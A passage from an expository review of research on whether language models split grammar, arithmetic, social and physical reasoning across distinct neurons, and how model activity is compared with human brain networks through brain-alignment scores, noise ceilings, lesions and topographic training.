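Shared templates could also explain the overlap. The seven physical tasks about outcomes all present two solved examples followed by a new case, for which the model has to pick the right one of two labels. A general mechanism for copying the pattern of the examples would be common to all seven. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that circuits can change with the sentence template, so keeping the template the same could well increase overlap.

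The existing data could test whether templates or domain drives the overlap, because three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. The emotion task with examples should share more neurons with the buoyancy task if templates drive the overlap, and more with the emotion task without examples if the domain does. The average overlap of 4.7% between physical reasoning and other domains is the highest in the study, as one would expect if templates had some influence. Overlap figures for individual pairs of tasks would show how much influence they had.

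### What GPT-2 can rule out

The researchers also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, using all 46 tasks, and offer this baseline as evidence that the division does not come from the data. The model got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The last three scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem.

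Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.7 times as high within domains as between them. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each of the large models. Leaving out the language tasks reduced the difference to 0.17, while leaving out any other domain did not reduce it. So GPT-2 separated language from the rest but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning, whose tasks it could not solve. Han and colleagues conclude that the division between domains depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks and does not follow from the tasks' wording.

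This rules out the simplest artefact, in which the prompts would produce the same groups in any network. It is weaker evidence against the influence of templates and answer words, because attribution patching looks for neurons that shift a model's output from one correct answer to the other, and GPT-2's output hardly shifts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) explains that when the answers are fixed in advance, the method targets a circuit that would give the right answer, and a model that is usually wrong may not use that circuit. Its alternative is to record the model's own answers to, say, 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and look for the neurons behind the model's preference for those answers.

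If a model fails a task, its scores are therefore likely to be mostly noise, which produces little overlap between tasks. A competent model could have neurons that promote numbers in every arithmetic task, and GPT-2 could lack them because it never reaches the point of choosing the right number. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% for a task is 37 neurons, and overlaps between sets that small are erratic.

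A comparison within one model would be fairer, because the size, training and architecture would be the same. OLMo-2 failed 11 of the 46 tasks. If the neurons it uses for those tasks are not divided by domain, but the neurons it uses for the other 35 are, then success on a task must affect the division.

### Modules without preset domains

Han and colleagues started with four domains from neuroscience and asked whether the neurons fit them. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sorted all of a model's MLP neurons into modules by activity alone, then looked at what each module responds to. They used the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

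Their material was 8,400 prompts in equal numbers from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They set aside 1,400 of these for testing. For each prompt, they averaged the size of a neuron's activity over all the tokens, then rescaled the results so that neurons with large and small values could be compared. The aim was to divide both the neurons and the prompts into *K* groups, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of prompts. The quantity to maximize is

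*L* = *ξ* × *B*

Here *ξ* is the average activity over all combinations of a neuron and a prompt in the same module. On its own, *ξ* would favour one huge module and many tiny ones, so *B* rewards modules of similar size. *B* is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. The harmonic mean is very sensitive to small values, so *B* is 100 for two modules of size 100 but only about 2 for modules of size 199 and 1.

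Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the procedure starts from a rough grouping and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest *L*. It then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt changes module.

In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, each group of neurons was clearly most active on its own prompts. To test whether the modules carry useful information, the researchers described each new prompt by the average activity of each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the prompt's category from those ten numbers. It was right 75% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Modules from K-means, a standard clustering method, gave 71%, so much of the information about categories is also available from ordinary clustering.

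To name each module, the researchers gave another language model the prompts that activated it most and asked what they had in common. Some modules correspond to abilities, such as programming and mathematics. When the researchers increased the number of modules, large ones split into related parts. For example, a programming module split into one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and systems. In the 3-billion-parameter model, neurons for short, direct questions were most numerous in the first two layers, and neurons for programming were most numerous in layer 23.

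Other modules match no human brain network. With five modules, the groups of prompts were instructions to play a role or follow a format, short questions, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming contests. These groups are kinds of text, and they do not resemble a division between language and reasoning or between social and physical reasoning.

The method could hardly have found a language network, because it rescales each neuron's activity relative to that neuron's average over the prompts, and every prompt contains language. A neuron that is equally active on all of them therefore shows no preference. Yu and colleagues require every neuron to belong to exactly one module, so even this neuron must be assigned to one, and the modules cannot overlap. They also report no ablations, so their study doesn't show whether a model needs its programming module to write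 programs.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* uses a different kind of network analysis, linking skills to parts of models, and finds less modularity. It identifies distinct clusters, but not the highly localized specialization of some biological systems. It likens this arrangement to the more distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains.

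The two approaches could be combined. Han and colleagues have a score for each neuron on each of the 46 tasks, and grouping the neurons by those scores would show which abilities involve the same neurons, judged by the neurons' effects on the answer. If researchers also let the data determine the number of groups and allowed a neuron to belong to several, the analysis would not assume the four domains or their separation in advance.

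## Which human brain networks language models predict

Han and colleagues did not compare their models with brain recordings. Researchers who do usually measure brain alignment, which is how well a model's activity on a set of sentences predicts the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same sentences. If a model had counterparts to several human networks, its activity should predict activity in all of them, and different units should best predict different networks. Most of the evidence so far concerns the language network.

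### From sentences to a brain score

Volunteers read a few hundred sentences in a scanner, which gives one response per sentence for each voxel. The researcher runs the same sentences through a model and records the activity of some set of units, such as one layer of the residual stream. For each voxel, a regression then looks for weights that turn the units' activity, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into the voxel's response:

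predicted response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

There are often more units than sentences, so an ordinary regression could fit the recorded responses perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new sentences. Ridge regression reduces this problem by choosing the weights that minimize

sum of squared errors + *α* × sum of squared weights

A larger *α* shrinks the weights. The researcher fits the weights on, say, 80% of the sentences, predicts the responses to the other 20%, and correlates the predictions with the recordings. If the predictions for four held-out sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the recorded responses are 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. The researcher then repeats this with other sentences held out and averages the correlations.

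Every voxel gets its own weights, so a high score means that a weighted sum of the units captures information about what makes the voxel respond more or less, even if no single unit behaves like the voxel.

### Noise ceilings

Brain recordings differ somewhat even when the same person reads the same sentence twice. No model can predict this noise, so researchers often divide a model's correlation with the recordings by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach.

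The most direct way to estimate the ceiling is to repeat the material. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses ten recordings of responses to the same story. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, also use ten presentations of one story and split them into halves. If a voxel's average responses in the two halves correlate at *r*, then

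ceiling = √(2*r* / (1 + *r*))

With *r* = 0.4, the ceiling is √(0.8 / 1.4) ≈ 0.76. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.3 with the voxel's average response gets a corrected score of 0.3 / 0.76 ≈ 0.40.

Correcting for the ceiling can change how brain areas compare. Suppose a model scores 0.30 in a language area with a ceiling of 0.60, and 0.10 in a frontal area with a ceiling of 0.20. The raw score is three times as high in the language area, but the model reaches half the ceiling in both areas.

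Most language experiments present each sentence only once, so Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) estimated the ceiling in *The neural architecture of language* by predicting one volunteer's brain activity from the other volunteers' and extrapolating to an infinite number of people. They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from the language network. GPT2-XL reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories.

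These percentages depend heavily on the ceiling. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, re-estimated the ceiling for the same three datasets and added two more. The last column gives the corrected scores of SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) at the end of training.

| Dataset | What people did | Ceiling in Schrimpf and colleagues | Ceiling in *From Language to Cognition* | SmolLM2's corrected score |
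|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | read short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | 0.086 and 0.144 (two experiments) | 1.05 |
| Fedorenko | read eight-word sentences, with electrodes on the brain | 0.17 | 0.222 | 0.82 |
| Blank | listened to stories | 0.20 | 0.178 | 0.13 |
| Tuckute | read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences | – | 0.559 | 0.63 |
| Narratives | listened to stories | – | 0.181 | 0.05 |

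The two estimates for the Pereira data differ by a factor of two to four. A score above 1 means that the model predicted people's brain activity better than the estimated ceiling allows, so the ceiling must be too low or the score too high. SmolLM2's average of 0.54 combines scores ranging from near 0 to above 1. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines how far such ceilings can be trusted.

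### Language-selective units against random ones

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether the units they had selected with sentences and non-words are especially good at predicting the language network. They used the Pereira and Tuckute recordings and ten models. They kept between 0.03125% and 1% of each model's units, or 41 to 1,310 units for Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are raw correlations, not adjusted for a noise ceiling, which is reasonable because the selected units and the comparison units predict the same recordings.

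The language-selective units predicted brain activity significantly better than random units when the sets were small, but random units did about as well when the sets were larger.

This result is expected if the relevant information is spread through the model, as information about grammaticality partly is. A regression can combine weak traces from 1,310 random units, but 41 random units contain too little information. The localizer therefore finds units where the information is concentrated, but other units hold it too. If the model kept the information only in a separate language network, random units from the rest of the model would perform poorly no matter how many the researchers used.

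Brain alignment and ablation therefore give different results for the same models. Zeroing a random 1% of units did little harm to most models, yet a random 1% can predict the language network about as well as the selected units can. A unit can carry information that helps a regression predict brain activity even if the model barely depends on that unit.

The number of units also affects comparisons between models. Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models predicted brain responses better, but larger models also give the regression more predictors. When *From Language to Cognition* used the localizer to pick the same number of units from every model, average brain alignment fell slightly between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

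### Inside and outside the language network

Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models predicted activity in the language network better than in other parts of the brain. Later studies mostly agree that the language areas are well predicted, though accuracy varies within the network. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models with recordings from speakers of English, Chinese and French. Alignment was highest in the posterior temporal lobe for every combination of model and language. The paper gives ceiling-corrected scores by region for three of the models, including a multilingual one and a mainly Chinese one. In *The language network occupies a privileged position among all brain voxels*, Ayesh, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-2 model predicted only about half of the language voxels well, so a voxel can be selective for language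 without being well predicted by a language model.

Areas outside the language network can score higher than those in it. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), people listened to a story in English, Mandarin or French, and a multilingual text model predicted the primary auditory cortex best, as measured by raw correlation. It also predicted the language areas and the default mode network well. The default mode network is a set of areas involved in remembering, imagining and following a story. A text model receives no sound, so it probably predicts auditory cortex from features that text and sound share, such as the number of words in each two seconds.

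*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* looked for areas that respond to meaning whether or not it arrives as language. Seventeen people saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", as a word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a labelled picture. For each voxel, the researchers correlated the responses to the 180 concepts between each pair of formats and averaged the three correlations:

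consistency = ⅓ [*r*(sentences, pictures) + *r*(sentences, word clouds) + *r*(word clouds, pictures)]

A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats gets a high consistency score. Fifteen models, some trained only on text, predicted activity better in voxels with higher consistency, including areas that respond only weakly to language. People also saw the concept's name beside each picture, so some of the consistency could come from reading the same word three times. But reading is unlikely to explain most of the consistency in areas that respond weakly to sentences, so the result is fair evidence that models also predict brain areas outside the language network.

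The multiple demand and theory-of-mind networks are harder to assess. *From Language to Cognition* leaves them out because the public recordings come from people reading or listening to ordinary text, which does not reliably engage these networks. Their activity also varies a lot between people, so the ceiling is very low. A model may therefore get a low raw score on the multiple demand network because there was little signal to predict, not because it lacks anything resembling that network.

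Dividing by the ceiling only partly solves this. If the true ceiling is 0.05 and the estimate is off by up to 0.03 in either direction, a raw correlation of 0.03 could be corrected to anything from 0.38 to 1.5. Even a perfectly corrected score would only describe what the multiple demand network does while someone reads a passage, which may involve paying attention more than solving problems.

### One model turned into six experts

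Sourati and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by comparing versions of the same model. They made six "experts" from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They did this once by prompting the model, for example telling it that it is an expert in reasoning and planning, and once by fine-tuning it on texts about the domain. They then tested whether each expert predicted activity in the brain areas for its own domain better than the other five did.

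For two sets of story recordings, they defined the areas from an automated survey of published brain scans. For the Pereira recordings, they used the multiple demand network for reasoning, the default mode network for social content and the language network for abstract meaning.

In each area, they ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside that area than outside it. Random ranking would put the matching expert at 3.5 on average, so the measure is

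displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

Displacement is 0 at chance and 2.5 if every expert comes first in its own area. It was above zero in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly above zero in 12. The clearest case was Llama-3-8B with prompts, using data from three people listening to stories. All six matching experts came first or second, and displacement was 1.56.

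The average over the 18 combinations was 0.55, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each one. When they assigned the experts to areas at random and picked the best layer in the same way, the average was still 0.31. The difference is statistically reliable (*p* = 0.0002), but more than half of the 0.55 could come from picking the best layer.

The effect on prediction was also tiny. The matching expert's correlation exceeded the others' average by at most 0.0065, and usually by about 0.001. Accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed, because each expert predicted some areas better and others worse.

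Six control versions trained on the same mixture of all the domains usually matched brain areas less well than the experts did. So did control versions of Llama trained on stylistic changes such as pirate English, although these differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts. The shift therefore depends on the kind of content, not just on changing the model.

One further test fits less well with the idea that the social expert predicts social areas because it represents a story's social content. In that case, its advantage should grow when the story turns to people's relationships, but for the prompted Llama, restricting the comparison to moments that matched an area's domain did not increase displacement. The researchers conclude that each expert represents the language as a whole differently. This makes it harder to say what information the experts share with the brain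 areas.

The experiment suggests that a model trained on text already contains information relevant to several brain networks, since a prompt brings out some of that information without changing any weights. It doesn't show that the model keeps this information in separate units, because a prompt can change activity throughout the model and the regression can use all of that activity.

### People who reason in the scanner

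To compare models with the multiple demand network properly, researchers need recordings from people solving problems. Most existing studies of the network group problems into hard and easy blocks and measure a single response per block, but a regression requires a response for each problem.

Some work has begun to compare models and people on reasoning. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) reports such signs for abstract reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models' effort matches people's when both look for the best explanation of something. These models are trained by rewarding correct answers and can write out more working for harder problems. But the same problems could be hard for models and people even if the models' activity didn't resemble that of any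 particular brain network.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) measures brain alignment for versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, alongside Qwen2.5 and Llama. It focuses on the whole brain and a frontal language area, so its results cannot show whether training a model to reason makes it more like the multiple demand network.

The neurons that Han and colleagues found would allow a sharper test. If the division in the models corresponds to the one in the brain, neurons selected for arithmetic and code should predict the multiple demand network better than neurons selected for grammar, and the grammar neurons should better predict the language network. Both comparisons would have to use problems that people solve in the scanner, repeated often enough to estimate a ceiling for each network.

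### Alignment during training

*From Language to Cognition* followed brain alignment through the training of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested 34 copies of each model, saved at different points over about 300 billion tokens of training text. They used the localizer to select the units that predicted brain activity.

Alignment with the language network stayed at the untrained level until about 128 million training tokens, rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion and then remained roughly level. The curves had much the same shape in models of very different sizes. Alignment with the primary visual cortex, measured on the Pereira data, barely changed, so the improvement did not extend to every part of the brain.

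The researchers compared these curves with scores on BLiMP and SyntaxGym, which measure formal competence, and on six benchmarks of functional competence, which cover science questions, common sense, and physical and social reasoning. Formal scores levelled off early, as alignment did, while functional scores kept rising. Formal scores therefore predicted alignment significantly better than functional scores. The researchers conclude that the human language network mainly encodes linguistic structure, and that models later "outgrow" it.

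That conclusion fits the other evidence on the language network, but matching curves are weak support for it. Anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would produce the same curve, including which words are common and which have similar meanings. Alignment also began to rise before the formal scores did. The researchers suggest that the tests miss gradual progress because they score answers only as right or wrong, which is possible. BLiMP and SyntaxGym mostly test syntax, but a 2023 study by Carina Kauf and colleagues, which the paper cites, concluded that word meaning contributes more than syntax to the similarity between models and the language network.

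The recordings also limit how much functional competence could have improved the predictions. Participants read short passages in the scanner and did not have to answer science questions or work out where an object would fall, so learning to do these things would not help a model predict their brain activity. The finding therefore concerns the language network during reading, and does not show how a model's alignment with other networks changes as it learns to reason. The researchers expect alignment with the multiple demand network to follow functional competence more closely.

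The SmolLM2 results cover a much later stage of training, from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The model's formal score was 0.81 at the start and 0.80 at the end, while its functional score rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Brain alignment fluctuated between 0.47 and 0.54 without a clear trend.

The models' behaviour also became less like that of human readers later in training. At first, the words to which a model assigned lower probabilities were increasingly those that people read more slowly. This relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. After about 2 billion tokens, brain alignment no longer correlated with either better prediction or a closer match to reading times.

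### Damaging a multilingual model

All these comparisons use intact models, whereas *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* damages models and measures how much worse they predict the brain. The brain recordings come from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their own language. The six models, from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, have about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

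The researchers scored parameters with the method Zhang and colleagues used to find core linguistic regions. They then set to zero the top 1% of the parameters that mattered for all three languages. This lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded activity across the whole brain by an average of 60.32%. The correlation fell most in the temporal and lower frontal areas of the language network.

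Removing these parameters also nearly destroyed the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The researchers acknowledge that this general breakdown could explain the loss of brain alignment. As evidence against this explanation, they cite their control, in which they removed random parameters, and the concentration of the losses in language areas. Neither fully rules it out. Removing random parameters does far less harm to a model, so the control doesn't test for damage this severe. The intact models also predicted the language areas best, so the largest drops would still appear there if every area lost 60% of its score.

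A better control, which the paper also proposes, would remove a different set of parameters whose loss harms next-word prediction equally. If brain alignment still fell more after the core lesion, the core parameters would matter for something beyond keeping the model working.

The smaller lesions are more informative. When the researchers removed parameters that mattered mainly for one language, the model kept working, but its predictions of brain activity worsened most for native speakers of that language. This is hard to attribute to general damage, because the same lesion had less effect on predictions for the other two groups. English and French lesions both worsened predictions more for English and French speakers than for Chinese speakers, which the researchers link to the similarity between English and French. But *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* argues that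 differences in alignment between languages depend on the model's training data, not on the structure of the languages.

These parameters are specific to French or to Chinese. Lesioning them tests whether the model uses the same parameters for different languages, not whether language is separate from reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to remove parameters important for arithmetic and check whether the model still predicts activity in the language network.

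After the core lesion, the models kept about 40% of their original correlation with brain activity, although at least one of them could no longer predict text at all. Some of a model's ability to predict brain activity may therefore depend on something much simpler than knowledge of language.

### Are brain scores too easy to get?

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) makes this case, partly by examining how researchers divide the data. In the Pereira experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences on one topic. Because blood flow changes slowly, neighbouring sentences also tend to produce similar recordings. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, neighbouring sentences can end up in different sets. The regression can then predict the recording for a test sentence just by detecting that it belongs with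 a training sentence.

Schrimpf and colleagues checked that their training and test sentences shared few words and phrases, but two sentences about accordions can share a topic and occur close together in the scan without sharing a phrase. *From Language to Cognition* tested how much this overlap matters by holding out entire topics. Raw scores for trained models fell by half, and scores for untrained models fell even more.

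Feghhi and colleagues also found that two simple features, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, could account for the scores of untrained models on the Pereira data. Longer sentences and later sentences may produce systematically different brain responses, and almost any network's activity contains some trace of length and position. In the study by Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling, only some 20 points less than after training. That result had seemed to favour the transformer's design, but the two features would explain it.

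The remedy is to give the simple features to the regression first and see how much the model adds:

model's own contribution = *R*²(model and simple features) − *R*²(simple features)

*R*² is the share of the variation in brain activity that the regression predicts. Suppose the model alone predicts 7% of it, length and position together predict 6%, and all three predict 8%. Then the model adds only 2 percentage points to what length and position predict, although its own score is higher than theirs.

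Defenders of brain scores point out that alignment falls when a trained model receives random tokens instead of the sentences people read, and that some alignment remains when researchers hold out whole topics. But untrained models still score about half as high as trained models under this stricter test, so holding out topics does not remove all the alignment that a network can achieve without learning language.

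The Tuckute recordings are less open to the criticism. All 1,000 sentences have six words, they are unrelated, and each person read them in a different random order. Differences in the number of words or in position within a passage therefore cannot explain how well a model predicts the responses. Tuckute, Fedorenko and their co-authors (2023) also used a GPT-based regression to search for new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects when new volunteers read them.

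This is a demanding test because the researchers chose the sentences before anyone had read them in the scanner. It shows that the regression captures something real about how strongly the language network responds to a sentence, though this could be something fairly simple, such as how unusual the sentence is. Predicting the network's average response is also easier than predicting the pattern across its voxels.

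Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text, and compared them with closely matched models that predicted brain activity well. The brain-misaligned models did substantially worse across more than 200 tasks covering grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. If brain scores reflected only the timing of the scan, removing brain alignment should not have damaged these abilities. The result still doesn't identify which information the brain and the models share, since training against brain data may remove useful features along with trivial ones.

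Even without these problems, a brain score would not explain why models and brains agree. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, while performance on the GLUE language tasks did not predict brain scores. They took this as evidence that the human language system is built to predict. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers another explanation, in which next-word prediction is simply a good way for a network to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could have acquired the same features by some means other than predicting the next word.

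## How separation arises in training and by design

Han and colleagues found that grammar and arithmetic depend on mostly different neurons in language models, even though training a model to predict the next token doesn't require it to keep the two apart. They suggest that this separation arises because computations that share neurons interfere with each other.

### Why a network might divide its labour

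Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, so brains could benefit from leaving most neurons silent during any one task. A transformer saves no energy this way, because it performs the same multiplications whether a neuron's activity is zero or large. Saving energy therefore can't be why parts of a language model specialize in different tasks, though it may have helped shape the brain.

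When the same neurons carry several signals at once, the signals may interfere with one another as a model processes a text. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel. The model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while parsing the sentence.

This explains why a model needs separable signals, but it can keep them separable without giving each one its own neuron. For example, a model that has to carry two numbers, *p* and *q*, could set one neuron to *p* + *q* and another to *p* − *q*. Each neuron would mix both numbers, but later layers could still recover them exactly, since half the sum of the two activations is *p* and half the difference is *q*.

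The nonlinear function inside an MLP neuron can cause errors when two numbers are mixed across neurons. A simple one replaces negative values with zero. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 2, neurons carrying *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* should hold 3 and −1, but the function changes the −1 to 0, and both recovered numbers come out as 1.5. Neurons that carried *p* and *q* separately would have avoided the error. The argument for separation is therefore stronger for MLP neurons than for the residual stream, which only adds up what the layers write to it. This may be one reason Han and colleagues found a clearer division in MLP neurons than the localizer studies found in residual-stream coordinates.

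Interference can also arise while a model learns, because an update that improves one ability may damage another. In the simplest form of training, one example changes an MLP neuron's output weights *v* by

change in *v* = −*η* × *a* × *g*

Here *a* is the neuron's activity, *g* is the rate at which the prediction error changes with each entry of the residual stream, and *η* is a small constant that sets the step size. If a neuron is silent on Python code, then *a* is zero and training on Python does not change its output weights. When a neuron is active on only one kind of input, training on other kinds therefore leaves its output weights unchanged.

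The classic research on this problem concerns networks that are trained on one task and then another, and lose the ability to do the first. Language models, however, are usually trained on all kinds of text mixed together. If training on a page of code makes a model worse at French, training on a page of French soon repairs the damage, so sharing neurons might slow learning without erasing what the model has learned.

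Han and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so they could not test either explanation. If collisions during processing are the main cause, the most separate abilities should be those often needed together to process the same text. If overwriting is the main cause, the most separate abilities should be those that models learn from different texts.

### Earlier networks that divided themselves

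Researchers observed specialization in other neural networks before they looked for it in large language models. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, on 20 simple tasks involving memory and decisions. According to Han and colleagues, such networks develop groups of neurons, each active during only one task. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognize both faces and objects in images, and it developed a separate subnetwork for each.

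Both networks had an easier problem than a language model does. Faces and objects look different, and the recurrent network received a signal specifying which task to do. A language model has to infer from the text which abilities to use, and the text often requires several at once.

In 2020, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber used weight masks and found less modularity. They froze a trained network's weights and searched for the smallest set that could still perform one function, by learning a mask that set the rest to zero. Different functions often used different weights. But networks that had to add two separate pairs of numbers tended to divide their weights by input and output rather than by operation. They learned addition twice, in different weights, although one adder could have served both pairs.

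### Languages separate, school subjects do not

The same distinction matters for language models. In their training text, Chinese and Python share few tokens, while a biology exam and a physics exam share most of theirs. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared both cases in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One set of domains was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other was exam questions in English, grouped into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

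For each MLP neuron, they averaged the size of its activity on each domain's text, giving *A*₁ to *A*₄, and calculated each domain's share:

share of domain 1 = *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄)

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for every domain. One that averages 3 on Chinese and 0.5 on each of the others has a share of 3 / 4.5 = 0.67 for Chinese. The researchers counted any share above 0.6 as a strong preference. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of a model's neurons strongly preferred one language or code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models strongly preferred an exam subject.

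A simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. The models therefore represent the subject, but no neurons are reserved for it.

Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for one domain, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. They excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons, which guards against outliers that complicate other ablation studies. Zeroing the neurons for one language, or for code, raised the prediction error on that domain by an average of 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest, which multiplies perplexity by about 6 and 29 respectively. The error on the other domains hardly changed. The largest effect was for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where perplexity on Chinese rose about 5,000-fold while perplexity on English rose by about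 1%.

Zeroing the neurons for an exam subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. The target subject lost more on average, so Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call this pattern flat, but the difference is tiny compared with the one between languages.

The reported sets of neurons for different languages also hardly overlap, with an intersection over union below 0.003. This is weak evidence of separation, because a neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves little for the rest. The sets for exam subjects barely overlap either, at 0.016 or less, even though those neurons are hardly specialized.

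Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on maths word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did, even though the problems are in English. Zeroing the English neurons made little difference in two of the three models. The test used only 150 problems, but the drops are much larger than chance variation would explain. The result fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share neurons, though the shared neurons may only handle digits and symbols.

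### Does the training text decide?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate parts of a model form only where the training text was divided into sections with different tokens. The way models learn makes this plausible. If Chinese text mainly activates certain neurons, training on it mainly updates those neurons, and they become more specialized for Chinese.

The researchers inferred the cause by comparing finished models, without varying the training text. A direct test would be to train two models on the same content, with all the biology texts for one of them written in an invented alphabet. If biology neurons appeared only in that model, the difference in tokens would be responsible. Many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons are also in the final layers, where they may do little more than make Spanish or Chinese words more likely.

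Armstrong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who found largely separate neurons for social and physical reasoning even though both kinds of problem are in ordinary English. One possible explanation is that school subjects don't correspond to specialized abilities, since a biology exam can require recall, logic and arithmetic. The studies also selected neurons differently, Armstrong and colleagues by how active they were and Han and colleagues by how much they affected the answer. A neuron can be active on every kind of problem but affect the answers to only one kind. Han and colleagues' models were also much larger, and larger models may have more specialized neurons.

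Grammar's separation is the hardest to explain from the training text alone. Almost every English text uses grammar, including the texts from which a model learns to reason, yet language was the most distinct of Han and colleagues' four domains. Collisions during processing explain this better than overwriting does, but overwriting seems to better explain the separation between Chinese and English, which rarely appear in the same sentence.

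### Giving units a place

Researchers can also build separation into a model. In the brain, neurons that respond alike tend to lie close together, which keeps their connections short. A transformer's units have no spatial position, so topographic models assign them one. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts some of a model's connections to nearby units. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the connections and instead penalizes the model during training when nearby units behave differently.

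They built a language model with 12 layers and placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP block on a grid of 28 by 28. For each pair of units within a small neighbourhood, they calculated how strongly the units' activities correlate and the inverse of the distance between them. If *r* is the list of correlations and *d* the list of inverse distances, the penalty is

penalty = ½ [1 − corr(*r*, *d*)]

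In a row of three units, the two neighbouring pairs are at distance 1 and the outer pair is at distance 2, so the inverse distances *d* are (1, 1, 0.5). If the activities correlate at 0.8 for the neighbours and 0.2 for the outer pair, the correlations *r* rise and fall exactly with *d* and the penalty is 0. If the neighbours correlate at 0.2 and the outer pair at 0.8, the penalty is 1. Training minimizes the prediction error plus 2.5 times the penalty for each block.

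The researchers gave every block a different random arrangement. Without this, the model lowered the penalty by copying one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

After training, the language localizer identified several clusters of language-selective units. Most clusters responded similarly to one another across the four conditions that separate word meaning from grammar, much as the areas of the human language network do. An otherwise identical model without the penalty matched the human responses less well. Before measuring, Rathi and colleagues blurred the activity of neighbouring units to imitate a voxel, which by itself makes neighbours look more alike. In a test with nouns and verbs, clustering was moderate in the units themselves and strong only after blurring.

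The topographic model predicted new text less well than the model trained without the penalty, with a perplexity of about 21.7 compared with 19.4. It also scored slightly lower on the BLiMP grammar tests, but about the same on the broader GLUE tasks.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* largely avoids this drawback by starting from an already trained model. The researchers took Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images and sound, and arranged the units of all its layers on one continuous sheet. They then trained it on about 4,500 videos to reproduce the original model's outputs, with a similar spatial penalty. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, has clusters for language, hard arithmetic, false beliefs, faces, places and voices.

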